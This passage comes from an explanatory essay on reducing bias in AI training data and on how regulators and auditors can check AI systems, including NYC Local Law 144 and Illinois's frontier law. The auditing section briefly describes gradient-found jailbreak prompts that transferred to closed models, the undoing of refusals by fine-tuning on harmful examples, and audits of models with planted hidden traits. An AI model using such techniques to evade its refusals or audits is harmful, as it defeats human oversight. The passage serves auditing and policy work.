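| Add counterfactual examples | Copies every application with the group switched and the decision unchanged | The rest of the copy still looks like the original group |

All but the first and fifth bring the two groups' hiring rates in the data to about 48%, the company's overall rate.

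### Reweighting the 100 applications

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders set out the standard version of reweighting in 2012. They ask how many people from each group the company would have hired if group made no difference. It hired 48% overall, so it would have hired 28.8 of the 60 people in group A. It actually hired 36, so each of those records gets a weight of 28.8/36 = 0.8. In general, for group $g$ and decision $y$,

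$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 36 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Group A, rejected | 24 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| Group B, hired | 12 | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| Group B, rejected | 28 | 20.8 | 0.74 |

Training then multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so an error on someone hired from group B counts twice as much as an error on someone hired from group A. After weighting, the hiring rate is 48% in both groups, and the developer has not altered or invented any records.

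A tool trained on the weighted records can still favour group A. Suppose its inputs omit an applicant's group but include whether she has a degree from the local university. In group A, 48 people have that degree, compared with eight in group B.

| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, local degree | 30 | 18 |
| Group A, no local degree | 6 | 6 |
| Group B, local degree | 6 | 2 |
| Group B, no local degree | 6 | 26 |

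In the original records, the company hired 64% of people with the degree and 27% of people without it. After weighting, the figures are 57% and 35%. If the tool recommends everyone whose chance of being hired is above one half, it recommends exactly the people with the degree, whether it learned from the original or the weighted records. That is 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a wider gap than the recruiters produced. If the tool gave scores instead, reweighting would help somewhat, cutting the gap between the groups' average scores from 22 points to 14. The developer could delete the degree from the data, but a real application contains many such details, and some of them matter for the job.

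Reweighting also assumes that equal hiring rates are the right target. If the assessor in the earlier example was right that only 12 people in group B were qualified, a tool that picked 48% of the group would pick 19 people, at least seven of them unqualified. If the assessor overlooked eight qualified people, all 19 could be qualified. So the same weights may correct a bias or introduce one, and the records don't show which.

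### What happens in language models

A language model's training text isn't labeled by group or decision, so developers can't apply these weights directly. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still calls better and more balanced data one of the "most direct and effective solutions" to bias, but recent experiments are less encouraging.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 snapshots of models at different points in their training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so, such as a claim that Italy is full of "lazy" or of "diligent" people, and counted how often the model assigned the stereotype a higher probability (50% would mean no preference). In the smallest OLMo 2 model, from a family whose developer publishes its training data, the preference for stereotypes appeared within about the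 first 7% of pretraining, the long initial stage on general text, and then stayed roughly level. The preference tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the training text. The model seems to learn stereotypes in the same way and at the same time as it learns ordinary English.

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both of their tests, but the race score rose on one test and fell on the other. On one of the tests, the religion score got worse whichever source they left out of one large collection. Blending two collections in various proportions gave overall scores between 61% and 63.5% on that test, and a blend scored worse than either collection alone.

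Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ten smaller models trained on identical data, with only the random settings changed, varied by almost four points in overall score on one test and by 19 points on stereotypes about physical appearance. On the same test, keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top tenth raised the overall score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Both changes are within the range that chance alone produced. A developer that reports results for one model before cleaning and one after has therefore shown very little about whether the cleaning reduced bias. But nobody designed the 25 mixtures to reduce bias, so the experiment does not show that a targeted effort would fail.

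Later training on worked examples and ratings of answers may not remove the bias a model learned from its pretraining data. Yahia and colleagues found that it strengthened stereotypes about professions by 14% and 10% in two families of models and weakened them by 9% in a third. They also scrambled the model's internal signal for the group in question, which weakened the stereotype, and then restored signals one at a time to see which brought it back. Signals copied from the model as it was before the later training restored the stereotype about as well as the later-trained model's own signals. This is good evidence that the later training left the original association in place, at least in these small models. They conclude that debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but none of the changes they made to the pretraining data worked reliably either.

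Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, looked at what a model writes instead of which sentence it prefers. They asked OLMo 3, at four stages of training, for thousands of stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's sex. Each stage of later training raised the odds that the worker was a woman, eventually to 3.14 times those of the original model. (If the original had made half of the workers women, the final version would make about 76% of them women.) Except in heavily male occupations, the original model already wrote about more women than American employment figures would suggest. Later training therefore moved the model further from the real workforce for most jobs, and the occupational stereotypes remained.

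Gadhia and colleagues then searched the worked examples for an explanation. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations were linked mainly to men. Anyone checking these examples for bias would probably have expected the model to write about men more often than women. This complicates a legal duty that covers the dataset, because the dataset was a poor guide to what the model would do.

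Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, studied an earlier OLMo model. According to Gadhia and colleagues, the model exaggerated the links between sex and occupation in its training text, and later training reduced some of the disparities but left the stereotypes in place.

Training after pretraining can add a bias that cleaning the original text would not have prevented. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), models that have only been pretrained almost never change their answers to follow a hint about what the user wants to hear, while the finished versions do. This evidence comes from one family of models and concerns flattery, not bias about social groups.

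Some evidence suggests that the effects of changing pretraining data last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the text portrayed AI systems, and models trained on more favourable portrayals behaved better even after all the models received the same later training. Cleaning the data may therefore be worthwhile if someone knows which text to change, but nobody yet knows this for stereotypes.

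### What filters take out

Developers of language models often filter web text to remove abuse and pornography. This can make the data less representative.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over English web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. One quality filter, meant to keep only well-written pages, removed 33% for women and 45% for men. They conclude that filtering affects women most, but this quality filter affected men more. Women made up about 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By their figures, the word list would lower that share to 21.2%, and the quality filter would raise it to 24.7%.

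The effect on smaller groups may be larger. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that the same word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Those percentages overstate how much text the list deletes, because the sample contained only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

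In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a widely used collection of web text whose makers had deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only 6% of those in the English typical of white Americans. It also removed pages about sex education and ordinary writing by gay people. A developer that filters out slurs to protect a group can therefore end up training its model on very little of that group's writing.

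### Earlier attempts at balancing

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Tianlu Wang and colleagues selected photographs so that each activity or object appeared equally often with men and with women. Models trained on these photographs still linked activities to people's sex more strongly than the data did, probably because of details in the photographs that nobody had labelled. For example, if children appear more often beside women who are cooking than beside men who are cooking, a model can learn to associate children with both cooking and women.

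*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hid it. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. The methods made "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", so the usual measure of bias fell sharply, but "nurse" remained close to other stereotypically female words. When a program sorted the most biased words into two clusters after one of these methods had been applied, the clusters matched the original male and female bias for 92.5% of the words.

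Balancing has had some success since then. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, reweighted pairs of images and captions used to train models that match the two. They corrected both how often each group appeared and what it appeared with, and the first correction worked better. Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying images but worse at finding the right image for a caption, though better data and model designs seemed to offset the loss.

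### A test of removal

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to its app users and software developers, and promised to publish the weights for download by 4 November. Moonshot did not want to give the public too strong a hacking tool. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the model's hacking ability to security material in two later stages of training, removed that material and kept the general programming tasks.

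Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of a model trained with and without a particular kind of data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the remaining improvement presumably came from ordinary programming practice, which taught the model the skill indirectly, just as the local degree indirectly gave the hiring tool information about the applicant's group.

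Moonshot built the model on K3 and left K3's pretraining unchanged, so this was not a test of complete removal. A link between women and nursing is probably harder to remove than documents about breaking into computers, because those documents have a recognisable subject, whereas the link comes from millions of sentences, nearly all of them harmless.

### Can a law demand elimination?

Some people would like the law to require developers to eliminate bias from their data. The argument that this cannot work as a legal standard has four premises and a conclusion:

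1. No imperfect tool is unbiased by every common measure, unless the groups have the same share of qualified people.
2. A dataset that is unbiased by one chosen measure can still produce a biased model.
3. No test can prove that a model's remaining bias is zero.
4. Removing everything that carries information about a group would remove a great deal that is useful.
5. So no developer could comply, and regulators would have to ignore the duty, enforce it against whomever they chose or treat it as a duty of reasonable effort.

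The first premise follows from the theorems about fairness measures, and the experiments on balanced data support the second. The third is true but proves little, because the same holds for most things the law regulates. If a tool selected people from two groups at the same 40% rate, a test on 100 people from each would still show a gap of seven points or more about a third of the time. A law can allow a margin of error for this. The fourth premise is weaker for a hiring tool than for a chatbot. A hiring tool can often do without a suspicious detail, but a chatbot would be useless to a pregnant woman if its developer had deleted every text that connects women with pregnancy.

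The argument holds against a requirement to "eliminate" bias. But Article 10 only requires developers to "detect, prevent and mitigate" certain biases, and even a stricter law need not demand perfection. American drinking-water rules, for example, set a goal of zero arsenic but only require water companies to meet a legal limit of ten parts per billion.

A law on hiring tools could similarly require a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 on a specified sample of recent applicants. The company in the example, with a ratio of 0.5, would fail. It could pass by hiring 20 people from group B instead of 12, but also by hiring 22 from group A instead of 36, which would help nobody in group B. A threshold therefore needs a second requirement, such as a limit on how many qualified people the tool rejects.

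Since 1991, US federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different pass marks by race or sex. Reweighting the training data may well be lawful, because it changes how the tool learns and the tool then applies the same rule to everyone, but the question is open.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A law can also require developers to look for a less biased alternative instead of setting a numerical limit. American employment law already contains a version of this rule. If a selection method disadvantages a group but the employer proves that it is necessary for the job, an applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

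Such alternatives were hard to find when the method was a written exam, because somebody had to design a new exam. A developer can train hundreds of versions of a model by changing the inputs, the weights on the records or the random starting point, and then compare them. Suppose the most accurate version classifies 84% of applicants correctly and has a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, while another classifies 83% correctly and has a ratio of 0.75. If the developer tested both versions on 1,000 applicants and their results differed for 100, chance could easily explain the one-point difference in accuracy, and the developer would have little reason to sell the first version.

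Differences in bias between models can also be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues found that the random settings that produced the least stereotyped model on one test did not do so on the other, and that the ranking of the models kept changing during training. They advise against choosing a model by comparing random settings. A developer that trains hundreds of versions and picks the one with the best ratio will be choosing partly on luck, so it needs to check that version on applicants it did not use in the search.

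People can also disagree about how much loss of accuracy is acceptable to make a model fairer. The American lender Upstart let a law firm review its credit model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The review ended in 2024 without consensus on whether a less discriminatory version was accurate enough to count as a real alternative. A statute could settle this in advance, for example by requiring the fairest version whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the most accurate one.

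A duty to search for a less biased version of the model suits the evidence better than a duty to clean the data. It applies to the model's decisions, where the harm occurs, and it doesn't depend on whether any particular method, such as reweighting or relabelling, works in general. But it only requires the developer to try, so the law would have to specify how many versions to train and what to vary. Otherwise, a developer could train three nearly identical models and report that it had found nothing better. The duty is also much easier to apply to hiring tools than to large language models, which are far too expensive to train hundreds of times.

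### China's sampling test

China's standard comes closest to a numerical limit on bad training data. The February 2024 version, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), lists 31 risks, nine of which are kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must contain none of the risks. Software must check at least 10% of all the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

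The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), keeps these figures but requires 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images. The figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires providers to filter all training data but sets no pass mark for the result. It does forbid them to use any source, such as a website, if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

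The sample of 4,000 is large enough for its purpose. If 96% of the data are acceptable, the standard error of the sample's result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{4{,}000}} \approx 0.003,$$

so the result will usually fall within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, however large the dataset. A dataset that is only 95% acceptable would almost never pass. One that is 95.5% acceptable would pass about 7% of the time, but a provider that drew ten separate samples would have about an even chance of passing at least once. A regulator could prevent that by drawing the sample itself.

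The pass mark for software is stranger, because the provider builds the software and a worse detector makes the test easier to pass. The data must score 98% on the software check but only 96% on the human one. If 4% of the data are unacceptable, they just pass the human check, but perfect software would find all 4% and the data would fail. Leaving false alarms aside, these data pass both checks only if the software misses at least half of what people catch.

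Sampling error is also much smaller than disagreement among the checkers. The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' study disagreed on 15% of the sentences when deciding which to remove, while the Chinese pass mark allows only 4% of items to fail. The sentences were unusually contentious, but both students kept most of them, so they would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance. A provider could probably change its result more by giving its checkers different instructions than by cleaning its data.

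The checkers also look for more than discrimination. The standard combines all 31 risks into one rate, so a sample of 4,000 items with 160 discriminatory ones would pass if nothing else were wrong. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values", including content that harms the national image. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a draft companion standard, notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. An article about discrimination against an ethnic minority in China might count as a failure, and removing it would then improve the score. The 5% rule could likewise exclude a whole website on which members of a minority describe how others treat them.

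Even when the checkers look only for discrimination, they judge one item at a time. The records of the 100 applicants contain no insults or discriminatory sentences, so they would all pass, although the company hired group A at twice the rate of group B. A million sentences like one about a nurse who finished her shift would also pass. The test can find offensive content but misses the under-representation, prejudiced decisions and patterns of association that make a model treat groups differently.

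A regulator could draw a sample of 2,000 past decisions from each group and have a panel judge the applications again without seeing the applicant's group or the original decision. It could then limit how much the groups differed in how often the panel overturned a rejection. If the panel overturned about 10% in each group, the measured difference would usually be within two percentage points of the true difference. The result would still depend on the panel, because members who shared the recruiters' prejudices would overturn few decisions.

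## How an outsider can check compliance

Anyone who checks one of the three duties from outside has to get the evidence and know that it is genuine. For example, a regulator can ask a panel to judge old job applications again only if the company hands them over, and the result means little if they aren't the applications the company actually received.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

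An inspector investigating a hiring tool could read the developer's test reports, send the tool invented applications, study its weights, count the people in its training data, visit the developer's office or interview its engineers. Black-box access lets the inspector send inputs and read the outputs, while white-box access also lets the inspector see the weights, code and internal workings.

| Evidence | Understanding the model | Stress-testing | Dataset bias |
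|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | What the developer says it knows | Which tests it reports, with what results | Where it says the data came from |
| Black-box queries | Whether its explanations and predictions match the output | Failures a tester can find by trial and error | Unequal results, but not their cause |
| White-box access | Whether a claimed mechanism exists | Failures that trial and error would miss; hidden abilities | Whether the model's internal signals reveal an applicant's group |
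| Training data | Little without the model | Whether test questions leaked into training | Who is missing, and whether the labels look fair |
| On-site inspection | Original notes and logs | Whether the tests took place as reported | Whether the data on file are the data used |
| Staff testimony | Doubts that nobody wrote down | Results the company left out | Why it kept or dropped certain data |

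An inspector checking for dataset bias has to test a model's decisions, even after examining its training data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that developers can get very different models from the same data by changing the settings or the starting weights. Finding too few women in the data, for example, is a good reason to test the model's decisions, but it doesn't establish that those decisions are biased.

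### Whether queries are enough

Until early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and see outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this leaves auditors guessing which inputs to try. An auditor who has the weights can instead use gradients, which are also used in training, to find which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer.

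White-box access also lets auditors retrain a copy of the model. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo a chatbot's trained refusals, so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be able to answer them. This matters most if the developer publishes the weights or someone might steal them. An auditor limited to queries also can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

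However, some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who had neither model's weights. They computed their prompts on openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence for the power of white-box methods, but it also means that auditors with only black-box access can get some of the benefit of those methods.

In partial reply, Cen and Alur argue that the law should guarantee at least black-box access, because it lets auditors test the model people will use, works the same way on any design and exposes few secrets. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. They accept that auditors can't learn a developer's intentions or working methods from queries, but think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process.

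Blind audits of models with planted traits come closest to testing whether auditors need white-box access, and their results are mixed. In Anthropic's first exercise, the teams with the weights and training data did best, but in the later benchmark, skilful questioning beat tools that read the network's internals. White-box access therefore seems well justified for attacks and retraining, but less so for reading what a model is "thinking". For an ordinary hiring tool, queries and past records would probably answer most questions.

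Developers object that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's computers without letting anyone copy the model, though nobody had yet designed one that was both flexible and secure. Auditors could also work in a locked room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, which have secrets of their own. AI companies also regularly hire one another's researchers, who may carry away more than a visiting auditor would. (Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for a living.)

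### How many records an auditor needs

Suppose a tool selects 40% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. For these two error rates, the normal distribution gives the numbers 0.84 and 1.96, and the auditor needs

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.4(0.6)+0.3(0.7)}{(0.4-0.3)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.45}{0.01} \approx 353$$

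records from each group. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a five-point gap (40% against 35%) takes nearly 1,500 from each.

Few employers receive equal numbers of applications from each group. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor needs about 3,500 applications in all, including 175 from that group. A firm that fills twenty posts a year may never receive that many applications.

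An auditor with query access needs far fewer cases, because they can send the same application twice and change only the applicant's group. Suppose the tool accepts the group A version and rejects the group B version in 10% of pairs, and never does the reverse. Six pairs with different outcomes, all favoring group A, would be unlikely by chance, and testing about 80 pairs gives an 80% chance of finding at least six. This test misses proxies, such as the local degree in the reweighting example, because they are the same in both copies of an application.

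The auditor also has to know who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which the other side has to overturn. If an auditor has only 100 records per group and measures the same 40% and 30%, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 23 points in favour of group A to three points in favour of group B. The tool passes if the regulator must prove that a gap exists, but fails on the same records if the developer must prove that the gap is smaller than ten points.

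### Proving which model the auditor saw

An AI company could pass an audit by presenting a model or dataset that differs from the one it uses. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in a similar way, with software that detected the test and reduced pollution during it. Auditors can make this harder by choosing which records to inspect and when, and by later sending the audit's inputs to the public product and comparing the answers. Technical records can also link the files the auditor saw to the files in use.

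Most such records rely on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, used hashes to build a training service that keeps a signed record of each run:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but can't run code of its own.
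2. The service trains the model in an isolated environment and notes the software and settings.
3. It computes a hash for every file that went in or came out.
4. It signs the list of hashes with a secret key.
5. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and can check whether a given dataset or model is the one on the list.

Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the service handles only simple prediction tasks on images and tables. A frontier developer, which writes much of its own training software, could not use the service in its current form. Users also have to trust whoever runs the service and keeps the key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer agency could back the service. Rival systems rely on secure areas inside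 the computer chip. These allow more freedom, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into them.

The record proves which data went in but not their quality, so a biased dataset in the correct format still gets a valid signature. The service also stops at the end of training, so an inspector still has to compare the hash on the list with the hash of the model the company runs.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method in 2023, called proof of training data, for cases where nobody independent watched the training. The developer hands over the data in the order the model saw them, the training code and copies of the weights saved along the way. It also has to fix the random numbers used in training by a method it can't manipulate. The inspector picks some stretches between two saved copies, repeats the training and checks that the weights come out almost the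 same. (Chips introduce small differences.)

Repeating 1% of the training costs roughly 1% of the original computing bill, which for a frontier model could be a million dollars or more. It is also a weak check by itself, because if the developer lied about ten stretches out of 1,000 and the inspector repeats ten at random, the chance of hitting a false one is about 10%. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computing and can cover every stretch. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it hasn't trained on, so each saved copy should be better at predicting the data that the developer says came just before it. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, less than a thousandth of the size of the largest models. A small amount of undeclared data could still go undetected, and the inspector has to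 see the training data, which companies guard closely.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the model's weights. To prove that a model meets a fairness limit, the developer can first publish a code that commits it to one set of weights. The auditor supplies test applications and a limit, such as a ten-point gap in selection rates. The developer runs the model on the applications and produces a proof that the committed weights stay within the limit, which the auditor can check quickly. Afterwards, the developer has to prove that its real decisions come from the same weights, because otherwise it could commit to a fair model and use another.

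*FairZK*, published in 2025, produced a fairness proof for a network of 47 million weights in under six minutes. It proved a limit on unfairness from the weights and summary facts about the data instead of running every case. Language models are much harder. In 2024, *zkLLM* took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one input correctly. At that speed, proving the results for the 706 applications in the sampling example would take about a week, which is slow but feasible for a yearly audit. Such proofs, however fast, still depend on somebody choosing the right measure and a representative set of applications.

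### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the longest-running test of a compulsory bias audit. The city passed it in 2021 and, after two postponements, began enforcing it in July 2023. Most of the employers it covers rent their tools from software companies that the city can't easily regulate, so an employer's auditor usually can't see the vendor's code or training data.

If the tool sorts applicants into yes and no, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The law calls the result an impact ratio, and the auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.82. An employer that interviews only the top 5%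 of applicants could publish this reassuring ratio and still interview hardly any women.

The figures must come from real applicants, and employers that use the same tool may pool their records. They can use invented test data only if they have too few records for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules don't explain what counts as statistically significant or how to make the test data. Auditors aren't allowed to guess the sex or race of applicants who didn't state it, so the figures leave those applicants out. The audit may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability, and there is no minimum ratio for passing.

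Besides publishing the summary, the employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation can cost at most $547,500 a year. The law leaves unclear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes what job seekers could find a few months later. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen applicant might. After the researchers had checked the finds and written to the employers, they had 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. (The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it says little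 about shops or warehouses.)

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 audits across the whole city by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They too report great difficulty finding them because the city keeps no central register.

### Why silence is unreadable

The Cornell study found no published audit for about 95% of its employers, but nobody can know how many of them broke the law, as Wright and colleagues explain. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may have to publish an audit, depending on how each says it uses the output in its decisions.

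The students' count of 18 published audits among 391 employers fits both high and low compliance. If 5% of the employers used covered tools, about 20 had to publish an audit, and nearly all of them complied. If 60% did, about 235 had to publish, and fewer than 8% complied. Some employers may also have published audits that the law didn't require, and one posted an audit with a disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

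Wright and colleagues call this public ignorance "null compliance". A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no tool, has never heard of the law, considers itself exempt, is waiting for an auditor, has put the page where it is hard to find or is holding back a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. The law changed that company's behaviour, but an outsider who found no audit couldn't tell whether the company had stopped using the tools or was breaking the law.

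Employers with bad results also have a good reason not to publish them. Federal discrimination law still applies, so posting a ratio of 0.6 may give evidence to applicants who sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search, and didn't reply when the researchers asked why.

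### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective".

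*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline 12 times to complain about a hiring tool, operators sent three of the calls to the right place.

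Two complaints don't show that applicants were content, because an applicant who never sees a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble spotting breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants most need an inspector in those cases.

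The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Firms that advise employers have predicted tougher enforcement since the audit, but they sell compliance advice, so their predictions are weak evidence that enforcement has become tougher.

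Outsiders could better tell what an employer's silence means if the city required every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to rank or screen applicants, and to file any audit in a public register. Some employers would lie, but an inspector could disprove a false "no" with a software invoice, which is much easier than reconstructing how much weight a recruiter gave a score. Illinois has instead amended its Human Rights Act, which since 1 January 2026 has required notice and forbidden employers to use AI in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer there can't avoid liability by keeping a bad result to itself, though an applicant still has to find out about it.

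### Who pays the auditor

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company. An auditor who meets this requirement can still want to please the employer in order to be hired again the next year.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some of them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things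 at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, where few firms have the skills to audit, but repeating a sample of another auditor's tests needs only a second team.

Legislators have often proposed mandatory outside audits for frontier developers and then dropped them. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, argues that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". Illinois kept its audit requirement, and a bill in Michigan also includes one.

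Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor examines compliance with only one section of the Act. That section requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and make no false statements about risk. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Some summaries make it sound broader. Levi and colleagues, for example, describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

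The auditor can still check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. An outsider could have learned from such an audit whether OpenAI had privately assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards. But an auditor can't fail a company for having a weak framework.

The Act gives the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention querying the model or seeing its weights, so a developer could argue that a compliance audit requires neither.

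The Act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. In Cen and Alur's terms, this "third party" is an external auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The Act doesn't specify who sets those standards, create a licence for auditors or limit how many years a developer can keep the same firm. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, bars the same firm from auditing a platform for more than ten years in a row. US accounting regulation goes further, with a national board that registers the auditors of public companies and sets their standards.

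The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. The attorney general can ask to see the report, but the Act's wording lets the developer redact that copy too. The Act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

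### What employees can report

Staff sometimes know things that outsiders can't learn by querying a system. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much weight as a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur report that the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider querying the news feed might have noticed many angry posts, but would have been unlikely to work out the weighting or discover that the company knew about the link to misinformation.

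An employee can also tell an inspector which documents to request, which tests the company left out of its report, or whether the audited model is the one in use. One person's account may be mistaken or spiteful, so it is mainly useful for showing an inspector where to look for records that can confirm it.

Illinois forbids frontier developers to silence or punish "covered" employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities. These employees can also use a state hotline. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send whoever made a report a monthly update, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, except to any director the report accuses. California's frontier law also protects whistleblowers, but New York's has no such provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. CSIS notes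 that a general whistleblowing directive already provides fairly strict protection in Europe.

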